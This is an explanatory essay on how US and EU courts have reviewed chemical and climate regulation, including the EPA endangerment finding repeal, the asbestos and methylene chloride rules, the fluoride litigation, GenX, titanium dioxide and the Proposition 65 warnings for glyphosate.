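| EPA may not find danger without setting standards at the same time, or separate the danger from the vehicles' contribution to it | Legal | Adopted |
| Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question this large (the "major questions" doctrine) | Legal | Adopted |
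| Ending vehicle emissions would hardly change the climate | Legal, resting on climate models | Adopted |
| The evidence of danger is too weak or uncertain | Scientific | Proposed, not adopted |

The agency wrote that its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding but was making no new finding. It also stopped relying on a sceptical report by the Climate Working Group, five scientists recruited by the Energy Department. A scientific ground would have been hard to defend because the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had concluded in September 2025 that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it.

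For the fourth ground, EPA accepted the climate models for the sake of argument. It estimated that if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be 0.037 °C cooler in 2100 and the sea 1.4 centimetres lower. Standards for new vehicles would achieve perhaps half of that. EPA called this trivial, noting that global temperature had varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025. Such variation would make the effect hard to detect, but the effect would still exist. A better argument is that the effect is small given the cost of the standards, which resembles Wilkey's complaint that EPA had not shown what removing one source would achieve. Wright's answer about the sleeping pills is harder to give here, because gasoline supplied about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. Still, this argument concerns whether the remedy is worth having and has no bearing on the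 finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous.

EPA's legal grounds for repealing the finding must be consistent with *Massachusetts*. In that case, the Court sent EPA back to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, which would have been pointless if the Act did not cover global warming. EPA answers that it had misread the decision, which never ordered it to regulate, and that later rulings, including *Loper Bright*, have narrowed agencies' powers. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court. If the judges accept EPA's reading, EPA could not restore the finding, whatever the evidence, unless Congress changed the Act. If they reject every ground, the finding stands, and EPA could repeal it only by challenging the science.

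### The litigation so far

Seventeen health and environmental groups petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, and the court had not issued a final decision by 8 December (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). The repeal covers only vehicles (Foley & Lardner, *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*), but in September EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants in a separate rule. Opponents have challenged that rule too.

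The vehicle case has moved slowly. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions and declined to schedule the main briefs until it had ruled on those motions, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* by Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal. On 29 July about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. They objected that EPA's proposed repeal had relied on the Climate Working Group's draft report to argue that vehicle standards have a tiny effect, while the final rule relied instead on modelling whose methods and data EPA had not disclosed before. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) calls the objection trivial and suspects the challengers of trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. Wilkey raised much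 the same objection in 1976, when EPA was adding restrictions.

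## Asbestos and fluoride: the US chemicals law in court

Seven months after the *Ethyl* ruling, Congress passed a general chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It lets EPA restrict or ban a substance that "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Until 2016 it also required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. In 1991 a court relied on that phrase to overturn a ban on asbestos.

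### The 1989 ban

Asbestos is a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. By the time it finished, EPA had spent $10 million and compiled a 100,000-page record, according to the campaign group EWG (2019).

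In July 1989 EPA issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives the way economists discount future money. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith overturned the ban without disputing that asbestos kills. He left it to EPA to decide whether different types of asbestos and lengths of fibre were equally dangerous. His main objection was that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new restrictions and one with no asbestos. The Act listed the agency's options, from a total ban down to milder measures such as warning labels. Smith read the Act as requiring EPA to start with the mildest option, work out the costs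 and benefits of each, and show that no milder option would reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it could impose a ban. EPA had skipped this because it thought no level of exposure was safe, much as OSHA had reasoned about benzene, but Smith answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

EPA's evidence of harm was about as good as such evidence gets, but the agency had not estimated, for each product, how many people would still die under a series of hypothetical milder rules. Each estimate adds assumptions for an opponent to attack, and Smith reviewed such estimates more strictly than courts review a species listing. The Act tells judges to set aside a rule that lacks "substantial evidence", and he held that this standard was more demanding than the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

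Smith also thought some of the bans cost far too much for what they achieved. He listed EPA's own figures for several groups of products.

| Product | Lives saved in 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
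| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |

Together these products accounted for about nine-tenths of the rule's cost but only about 40 of the lives it was expected to save. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total lives saved, at a much lower cost per life. Smith wrote that he would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes if the figures had been the only dispute.

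Smith rejected that part too because EPA had not examined the substitutes. Engineers the agency had hired to study the question were unsure that asbestos-free replacements would be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes. EPA left the problem to the road safety regulator. It also conceded that making plastic pipe, the likeliest replacement for asbestos pipe, might cause as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. "A death is a death," Smith wrote, whichever product causes it. He required EPA to respond when someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute. This part of the ruling is hard to fault, since a ban that moves people from one carcinogen to another may not save any lives.

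EPA weakened its own case in two ways. It counted lives saved only up to 2000, although a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 would face exposure for decades after that. It then argued that the lives saved after that year justified the most expensive bans. Smith replied that an agency may not choose a short period and then rely on what it left out. EPA also revealed only after its hearings closed that it had estimated exposure in some jobs from data on similar ones. Those estimates raised the rule's calculated benefits by more than a third, and the industry never had the chance to question them.

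EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists the few bans that survived: flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos. But according to the legal scholar Rothschild (2024), people long considered the Act ineffective after the ruling, and EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. Ten years of work had not been enough to support a ban on asbestos, so officials had little reason to expect more success with a substance they knew less about.

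### Risk first, cost later

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. EPA must now sort existing chemicals into high and low priority and evaluate the risk of each high-priority one. It decides whether the risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it is, EPA must issue a rule that removes the unreasonable risk. EPA still considers costs and substitutes when it chooses between restrictions, but Congress deleted "least burdensome", so the agency no longer has to work through the options in order from the least burdensome, as Smith required. The Endangered Species Act similarly separates the assessment of risk from the choice of response.

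The amendments also give EPA three years to complete a risk evaluation, with one extension of six months, and normally two more years to issue a final rule. EPA has often been late. In December 2019 it named 20 high-priority chemicals, whose evaluations were due by mid-2023, and in 2022 an official told Congress that many would miss that deadline.

EPA's decisions must be consistent with the "best available science" and rest on the "weight of the scientific evidence". To meet the first requirement, EPA must consider whether the methods suit the purpose, whether the information is relevant, how clearly the researchers documented it, how they handled uncertainty, and whether anyone independent has checked it. Congress did not define "weight of the scientific evidence". In this law, "best available" sets a standard of quality as well as a rule against waiting for better data, so a company can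 argue that EPA gave a weak study too much weight.

EPA has written procedures for these evaluations twice and proposed a third version in September 2025.

| | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weight of the scientific evidence" | Defined as a systematic review that follows a protocol written in advance | Definition removed, leaving the words of the Act | New definition, in line with a 2025 executive order on scientific standards |
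| What EPA judges | Each use of a chemical separately | The chemical as a whole | Each use separately |
| Workers' protective equipment | No rule, though early evaluations often assumed that workers wore it | EPA may not assume it | EPA would take account of it |

A protocol written in advance makes it harder for officials to pick studies that suit them, as Wilkey complained they had done for the lead rule. It also takes time. EPA argued in 2024 that a fixed definition could stop it from adopting better methods. Under the 2025 executive order, officials should judge each study's quality and relevance, including its design, whether others could replicate it, and whether its data are open, before combining it with the rest. Emphasis on open data could reduce the weight given to studies of patients or workers, whose records are private.

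The other two rows probably affect more decisions. If EPA judges a chemical as a whole, strong evidence about a few uses can support the finding of unreasonable risk. If it judges each use separately, it needs evidence of exposure for every use, and often nobody has measured that exposure. Assuming that workers wear respirators can turn an unreasonable risk into an acceptable one even if the toxicology is unchanged. The 2024 rule governs new evaluations unless EPA makes the proposal final.

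### Two bans in the same court

EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The largest users were chlorine plants, some of which have up to 12 years to convert. EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan a month later.

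The challenges went to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban. Chemical industry associations wanted the court to remove the parts of the challenged rule that affected their industry. A steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers, and health groups wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos. In May 2026 the American Chemistry Council (2026) and its allies withdrew some of their arguments and said they were not asking the court to vacate the risk evaluation. According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group and party to the case, the government's lawyer argued at the hearing that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear what chemical it could ever ban.

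The Fifth Circuit did not answer that question. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, it dismissed every challenge because no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. The industry's opening brief had devoted only two sentences to standing, which left the court "guessing" who the associations' members were and how the ban hurt them. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

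The ban survived because the challengers' briefs were badly prepared, so the outcome is not evidence that the amended Act makes bans easier to defend. A company covered by the ban would normally have little trouble showing an injury. But the Act allows only 60 days to challenge a rule, and that period ended in 2024, so the ban is fairly safe unless the challengers win a rehearing or the Supreme Court takes the case.

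EPA did worse when the same court considered the merits of a similar rule, on methylene chloride. The chemical is a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers, and its fumes have killed workers in enclosed rooms. In 2020 EPA evaluated 53 uses and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health. In 2022 it replaced those findings with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

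On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated both the rule and the risk determination. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence for EPA's decision. The court also rejected a challenge by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Losing the determination matters more than losing the rule, because EPA could have rewritten a faulty rule on the same finding but now has to establish unreasonable risk again before it can issue new restrictions.

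*East Fork* shows that EPA still faces close review even though Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. Congress kept the substantial-evidence test, and since *Loper Bright* judges have owed no deference to EPA's reading of the Act. The judges in the asbestos case declined to discuss what *East Fork* would mean for later challenges.

Other restrictions are still in dispute. The Fifth Circuit paused a lawsuit over EPA's rule on perchloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, so that the agency could revise the rule, including its workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). In August 2026 the California Attorney General (2026) and other states filed a brief defending the rule on trichloroethylene, another solvent, and EPA's decision to judge the chemical as a whole.

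Judges sometimes find that EPA has restricted too little. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, the Ninth Circuit held in May 2026 that a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE did not adequately address exposure through waste, recycling, wastewater and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it.

### Ordering companies to produce evidence

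Data on many chemicals are as poor as data on rare species, but EPA can require manufacturers to test their chemicals. The Act states that those who make and process a chemical should be responsible for developing information about its effects.

The legal threshold for requiring tests of a chemical is much lower than the threshold for restricting it. Under the original Act, EPA needed to find only that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, that data were lacking and that testing was necessary. The D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for inferring that anyone was exposed. The 2016 amendments also let EPA order tests, without a full rulemaking, whenever it needs information for a risk evaluation.

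In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals. One test was to feed it to bobwhite quail and observe their reproduction. EPA had a 1979 study of the chemical's short-term effects on chicken embryos but nothing on long-term effects in birds. The companies' trade association sued over the quail test, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled the order in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Karen Henderson.

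Before it requires tests on vertebrate animals, EPA has to consider alternatives such as computer models and explain why animal tests are still needed. In the order, EPA simply asserted that no alternative would work. Its files contained much better reasons. One program had found no chemical similar enough to compare, another predicted effects on aquatic species, and a third dealt with cancer in humans. The files also included a spreadsheet estimating the cost of the quail test at $288,283. But EPA had not published these files, and the association saw them only after it sued.

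Henderson refused to consider material that EPA had kept from the public until litigation. The Act requires substantial evidence "in the record taken as a whole", and she held that the record cannot include such material. She relied on the principle Ginsburg had applied to the lobster fishery, which limits an agency to the reasons it gave at the time. EPA argued that the association could have asked for the files, but Henderson replied that this did not relieve the agency of its burden.

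The ruling was a less serious defeat for EPA than it appears, because the agency could have avoided it by writing a few more pages. Most of what the court wanted already existed, but nothing showed that EPA had considered whether laboratories were available to do the work. The court also held, in EPA's favour, that the agency could choose an order over a rulemaking because it was faster, and that it did not have to show that birds encounter the chemical at toxic levels before asking whether it harms them. Requiring proof of exposure first would have defeated much of the purpose of the power. Henderson also refused to admit a consultant's report from the association, which could have sent it to EPA earlier.

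Publishing the evidence can expose errors, although it slows an agency down and some data about chemicals are trade secrets. Nobody had a chance to question EPA's asbestos estimates, which contained errors that outsiders could see. The estimates accounted for almost 80 per cent of the benefits for gaskets, and they assumed that more than 50,000 people worked in an area where EPA had earlier counted 768.

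### The fluoride petition

American water suppliers have added fluoride to drinking water since 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and more than three-quarters of Americans now drink from public supplies that contain it. The recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and EPA allows up to 4 milligrams per litre under a separate law on drinking water.

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets anyone petition EPA to regulate a chemical and sue if the agency refuses. In 2016 several groups petitioned for a ban on adding fluoride to water, arguing that it harms the developing brain. EPA refused in 2017, and they sued in California. In these cases the judge hears the evidence afresh, without deferring to the agency, and decides whether the petitioners have shown by a preponderance of the evidence that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

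Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020 but did not rule. He waited for the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, to finish a review of fluoride and children's intelligence, and held a second trial in 2024. In the final review, published in August 2024, 18 of the 19 studies that the program's scientists rated high quality linked higher fluoride exposure to lower IQ. The scientists concluded with "moderate confidence" that exposure from water containing more than 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. They found too little data to say whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect.

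In September 2024 Chen nevertheless found that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ. He used a method from EPA's own evaluations, which divides the lowest dose known to cause harm by the dose that people receive. EPA usually wants this margin to be at least 10, because some people are more sensitive than those in the studies. Chen reasoned that even if harm began only at 4 milligrams, the margin would be about 5.7 (4 divided by 0.7). If harm began at 1.5, it would be about 2.1.

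The judge wrote that he was not concluding "with certainty" that fluoridated water is harmful, only that the risk was enough to require EPA to respond. He left the form of that response to the agency, which could have chosen something much milder than a ban. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that no court had previously ordered EPA to start such a rulemaking after the agency denied a citizen petition.

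The ADA (2025), which represents dentists, and other health organisations urged EPA to appeal, saying that Chen had misunderstood the science on fluoridation. The American Academy of Pediatrics, among others, questioned the federal review itself. These critics are right that nobody has demonstrated harm at 0.7 milligrams, but that does not answer Chen's argument, because a safety margin exists to protect people exposed below the level where researchers have detected harm.

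The method fits fluoride badly because it was designed for contaminants, which do no good at any dose, while fluoride protects teeth at a dose not far below the one that may cause harm. No concentration could both provide the recommended benefit and pass the tenfold test. The amended Act excludes "nonrisk factors" from the finding, so the benefit to teeth seems to count only later, when EPA decides what to do. Before 2016, EPA could have weighed it at the start.

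### Why the Ninth Circuit vacated the finding

EPA appealed in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration continued the appeal but did not ask the court to review Chen's scientific findings, according to Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*. The administration argued instead that he had taken over the case.

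In *Food & Water Watch v. EPA* (2026), an unpublished decision of 21 May, the Ninth Circuit accepted that argument. In American courts the parties choose the issues and the evidence, and the judge is a neutral arbiter. Both sides had agreed not to present the toxicology review at the first trial. After Chen paused the case for a year and a half to wait for the review, both agreed that he should rule on the first trial's evidence alone. He insisted on seeing the review anyway. The appeals court called this "commandeering" the case, vacated the finding and told him to decide again "based solely on the first trial record".

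The court also sent back the question of standing. EPA contends that the only plaintiff whose injury could support the lawsuit lives where the water naturally contains fluoride, so ending fluoridation would not help that person. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, called the opinion "threadbare" and correctly told Courthouse News that it did not address whether fluoridation poses an unreasonable risk.

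The Ninth Circuit's rule protects the parties from a judge who goes looking for evidence. But in this case it means Chen must decide a question about children's health in or after 2026 on evidence from 2020, without the federal government's main review of the subject. The Act's best-available-science requirement applies to EPA's own decisions, and the appeals court did not discuss whether it affects a trial. An agency doing its own evaluation could not have ignored the review just because two interested parties wanted it left out.

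Bergeson and colleagues, who are lawyers and consultants to the chemical industry, object to the petition route. EPA normally spends nine to twelve months deciding whether a chemical is a priority and at least three years evaluating it, and the evaluation supplies the scientific basis for any rule. A successful petition skips both steps. They want Congress to send such chemicals to the start of the process instead. That would give EPA a sounder basis for its rules, but a group that had spent years in court would then have to wait about four more for EPA to finish its evaluation.

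Justice Elena Kagan gave the plaintiffs until 18 October 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, Chen must first decide whether the plaintiffs have standing. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025 without waiting for the courts, while legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota rejected bans. In January 2026 EPA started a new review of fluoride under the drinking water law, four years before the next one was due. EPA can use the 2024 toxicology review in that process, although Chen cannot use it in the lawsuit.

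## GenX, titanium dioxide and glyphosate: listing by hazard

Before EPA can restrict a chemical as an unreasonable risk, it has to estimate how much of it people are exposed to. The European Union and California list a substance because it is a hazard, without first estimating how much harm it is causing. They consider exposure and cost later, often when a company asks for permission or an exemption.

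### The European candidate list

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Larger quantities require more tests. The rule works only if the files are complete, but German federal agencies reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations they had checked for high-volume substances lacked required data.

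Registration lets a company sell a substance. The candidate list identifies "substances of very high concern", which the EU wants companies to replace. A national government, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, proposes a substance by submitting a dossier. ECHA invites comments and, if it receives any, passes the dossier to a committee of the member states. If the committee agrees unanimously, ECHA lists the substance; otherwise the Commission decides. By late 2025 the list had about 250 entries.

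Under Article 57 of REACH, substances can qualify for listing if they meet fixed scientific criteria for causing cancer, damaging genes or harming reproduction, or for persisting in the environment and building up in living things. Other substances can qualify under Article 57(f) if there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" on health or the environment that raise "an equivalent level of concern" to the effects of substances that meet the fixed criteria.

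ECHA has to establish how serious a substance's effects are from its intrinsic properties, such as its toxicity. It has more latitude in judging the level of concern. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2017 that ECHA may consider how many people the substance affects, how much it worries the public, and whether scientists can determine a safe dose.

Listing a substance creates duties to share information but does not ban it. From the day the listing takes effect, anyone who supplies an article containing more than 0.1 per cent of the substance by weight, such as a jacket or a frying pan, must give business customers the substance's name and enough information to use the article safely. Consumers are entitled to the same information if they ask. The Commission may later add the substance to Annex XIV of REACH, and from a set date companies need permission for each use. The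 Commission grants permission if the company shows that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

### The evidence on GenX

GenX is the common name for a group of fluorinated chemicals used to make non-stick coatings. Manufacturers adopted them to replace PFOA, an older fluorinated chemical that the EU put on its candidate list in 2013 and governments agreed to ban worldwide in 2019 (Food Packaging Forum, 2022). In March 2019 the Netherlands, where the American company Chemours has a plant, proposed listing GenX under Article 57(f). The member states' committee agreed unanimously in June, and ECHA listed GenX in July.

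The EU General Court's *Chemours Netherlands BV v European Chemicals Agency* (2022) describes the evidence, which was mixed.

| Possible harm or property | Evidence | How ECHA used it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to unborn young | Lighter foetuses in rats | Basis for listing |
| Harm to the liver, kidneys, blood and immune system | Repeated doses in rodents | Basis for listing |
| Harm to wildlife | Offspring of dosed mice 20 per cent lighter, but no toxic effect in quail | Basis for listing |
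| Persistence and spread in water | Chemical properties, supported by samples from rivers | Basis for listing |
| Cancer | Tumours in one rat study | Supporting information only |
| Build-up in the body | Uncertain | Not a basis |
| Reduced fertility | Inconclusive | Not a basis |

None of the basic findings was dramatic. In standard tests, which last from 28 days to a year, the animals recover when the dosing stops. ECHA argued that exposure outside the laboratory would continue, because GenX hardly breaks down, dissolves easily in water and does not stick to soil. Whatever companies release therefore stays and accumulates in the water that people and animals drink. Effects that are reversible in a laboratory could become irreversible, and harms that short tests cannot detect might appear after decades.

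This argument brings exposure into a finding that is officially about hazard. A substance that never breaks down builds up only if somebody keeps releasing it, and ECHA did not estimate how much would be released. It acknowledged that how people take in GenX was largely unknown, and that tests had not found it in Americans with long past exposure. The General Court, which hears challenges to EU agencies before the Court of Justice does, accepted the argument because continuous exposure followed from the chemical's properties and not from measured exposure. That reasoning describes persistence fairly but leaves out how much of the chemical is released.

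### Chemours in court

Chemours challenged nearly every step. It argued that no single effect was serious, but the General Court held that ECHA could consider the effects together because the regulation uses the plural "serious effects". Chemours argued that, unlike PFOA, GenX does not build up in the body. The court replied that Article 57(f) mentions bioaccumulative substances only as examples, and that "equivalent" concern need not be "identical". Chemours also said that some of the harm came from a biological mechanism specific to rodents. ECHA had considered this and cited dead liver tissue as a sign of another mechanism, and Chemours did not rebut this evidence.

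EU courts review scientific findings much as American courts do. They look for a "manifest error of assessment", and a challenger must produce enough evidence to make the agency's finding implausible. The agency must show that it considered all the relevant factors. Chemours did not produce enough evidence, and it could not rely on gaps in the data. The court wrote that uncertainty is usual in scientific assessment and does not prove an error, especially because REACH rests on the precautionary principle.

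Under Article 57(f), the difficulty of finding a safe dose counts as a reason for concern. The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of gaps in the evidence in the lobster case, where it told the Fisheries Service to disregard an effect that nobody could estimate. The rulings are consistent in one respect, because the American judge said that a legislature that wants precaution should put it in the statute, and the EU's legislators put it in theirs.

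The General Court rejected the company's practical objections because the company raised them too early. It had argued that GenX had a single registered use, that it already controlled its emissions, and that no good alternatives existed. The court held that a substance goes on the candidate list solely because of its hazards, so its uses, controls and alternatives matter only when the Commission considers authorisation. The court also doubted the company's factual claims, since more than 30 companies had notified ECHA of one GenX chemical and 99 of another.

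In *Chemours Netherlands BV v European Chemicals Agency* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Chemours's appeal in November 2023. The court held that ECHA could count the suspected link to cancer when judging the level of concern, even though the evidence was too weak to establish a serious effect. This makes the concern test very hard for ECHA to fail, because once it has shown serious effects, it can add weaker evidence, unknown effects and public worry, and the regulation sets no scale for measuring the total.

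### A mistake about dust

ECHA's committees also advise on hazard classification under a separate 2008 regulation. Companies must label carcinogens as known (category 1A), presumed (1B) or suspected (2). Classification in category 1A or 1B is enough to qualify a substance for the candidate list. Category 2 is not enough, but it requires warning labels and can trigger restrictions under other laws.

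Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, plastics, medicines and toys. In 2016 France proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred "suspected", and the Commission adopted that classification in 2020 for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less. According to a note in the regulation, reproduced in the EU General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

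The decisive evidence was a 1995 experiment by Uwe Heinrich and colleagues, in which rats that breathed very fine titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. But when rats breathe in more dust than their lungs can clear, the lungs become inflamed, and many otherwise harmless dusts can cause tumours. The committee therefore had to check that the rats' lungs had not been too overloaded for the study to be useful.

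The committee estimated the volume of dust in the lungs by dividing the weight of the dust by its density. It used the density of a single particle, but particles this small clump together, and the gaps in the clumps make them less dense. If a clump is half as dense as a particle, the same weight of dust fills twice the volume. The committee therefore underestimated the overload of the lungs.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the court found the committee's judgment of the study implausible because the committee had left out the clumping of the particles. The court also found the classification unlawful because a carcinogen must have the "intrinsic property to cause cancer", and titanium dioxide seemed to cause cancer only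 as particles of a certain size, in quantities that overwhelm the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed, and Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with them in February 2025. Ćapeta argued that the General Court had substituted its own scientific judgment for the committee's, since the committee had known about the clumping and chosen the standard density anyway. Ćapeta also argued that the committee's poor explanation did not prove it had ignored the issue. According to *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), Ćapeta would have annulled the classification on this ground only if the committee's choice was "scientifically impossible".

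The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the Court accepted part of Ćapeta's criticism, agreeing that the General Court should not have decided which density was right. But the Court found that nothing in the committee's opinion showed that the committee had considered the clumping when it chose the standard figure, and that scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a commentary by the law firm ALTIUS, observes that a court may identify an error in a technical assessment but may not supply the correct answer, and that the two can be hard to separate.

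The judgment is narrower than it sounds when Kila, whose firm advises industry, calls it a significant win for companies. ECHA lost because it failed to write down its reasoning, which is also why the Fish and Wildlife Service lost on the walrus. A fuller explanation might have saved the classification.

The Court of Justice declined to decide the harder issue of what counts as an intrinsic property. The General Court's reading has some logic, because a buyer learns little about titanium dioxide from a danger that any dust poses in large enough amounts. Yet almost every poison is harmless in a small enough dose, and asbestos also causes much of its damage through the shape and durability of its fibres. Ćapeta would have counted hazards that come from a substance's form or physical state. Until the Court of Justice rules on the issue, another attempt to classify titanium dioxide would face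 the same objection. The EU's 2022 ban on the pigment as a food additive rests on a separate assessment and still applies.

### California borrows a finding

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" or reproductive harm, which now has about 900 entries. After a chemical is listed, a business has 12 months to start warning people whom it exposes to the chemical, and 20 months to stop discharging it into sources of drinking water. A business is exempt from both duties if it shows that the exposure is low enough, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The state considers only hazard when it lists a chemical, and leaves businesses to prove that the risk is low.

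The state's own experts can list a chemical, but the law also requires the state to list chemicals that certain outside bodies have identified as hazardous. One of these bodies is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. The state takes comments on whether IARC made the finding, not on whether the finding is correct.

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence in people, mainly of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. The European Food Safety Authority and EPA reached the opposite conclusion, as ECHA did in 2017 under the EU's hazard classification rules. Because ECHA was also judging hazard, the difference between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The bodies gave different weight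 to the same studies, and they also used different evidence. IARC relies on published research, while regulators also consider companies' unpublished tests. Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. In 2025, for example, a journal retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, over signs that employees of Monsanto, Roundup's maker, had helped to write it.

Monsanto sued to stop California from listing glyphosate under Proposition 65. According to Justia's summary of *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), it argued that the state had unlawfully given its lawmaking power to an outside agency and denied manufacturers a fair procedure. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the state listed glyphosate in July 2017. The Court of Appeal affirmed the dismissal in April 2018, and the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case that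 August. According to the National Law Review's *California Court Upholds Labor Code Listing Mechanism*, the Court of Appeal pointed out that voters had adopted the measure partly because they thought state agencies had failed to protect them.

The voters' choice was meant to protect listings from local influence, since a governor cannot pressure scientists in Lyon and IARC does not consider Californian businesses when making its findings. But nobody in California can correct a mistake. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly group, raised that objection in its *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), pointing out that the state's own health office, which had to list glyphosate, had earlier found no cancer hazard in it.

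### The warning fails in federal court

Growers and farm suppliers separately challenged the warning under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as to silence them. American courts readily allow the government to require businesses to disclose undisputed facts. If the message is controversial, the state must show that requiring it directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

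A federal judge barred enforcement of the glyphosate warning in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed two to one in *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023). The majority objected that California was making sellers announce a danger that only "a small subset" of scientists accepted (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*). California had drafted milder versions, including one that mentioned EPA's contrary view, but the court rejected those too. Federal judges have since barred the state's cancer warnings for acrylamide in food and for titanium dioxide in cosmetics.

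The ruling left glyphosate on the list but removed the main duty that comes with listing, the cancer warning. Part of the problem was that IARC had called glyphosate "probably" carcinogenic, while the Proposition 65 warning called it "known" to cause cancer. A state can rely on an outside body's finding, but a warning that goes further than the finding is hard to defend. The court also counted how many agencies agreed with IARC, which is a poor test of whether IARC was right but a reasonable test of whether the claim was uncontroversial.

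### Whether warnings change exposure

The best evidence on Proposition 65's effects concerns manufacturers more than shoppers. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies environmental causes of breast cancer, interviewed 32 managers at large manufacturers and retailers, and 78 per cent said the law had led their companies to reformulate products. A company that removes a listed chemical needs no label and avoids private lawsuits, which account for most enforcement. Companies that agree to such interviews may be more conscientious than others.

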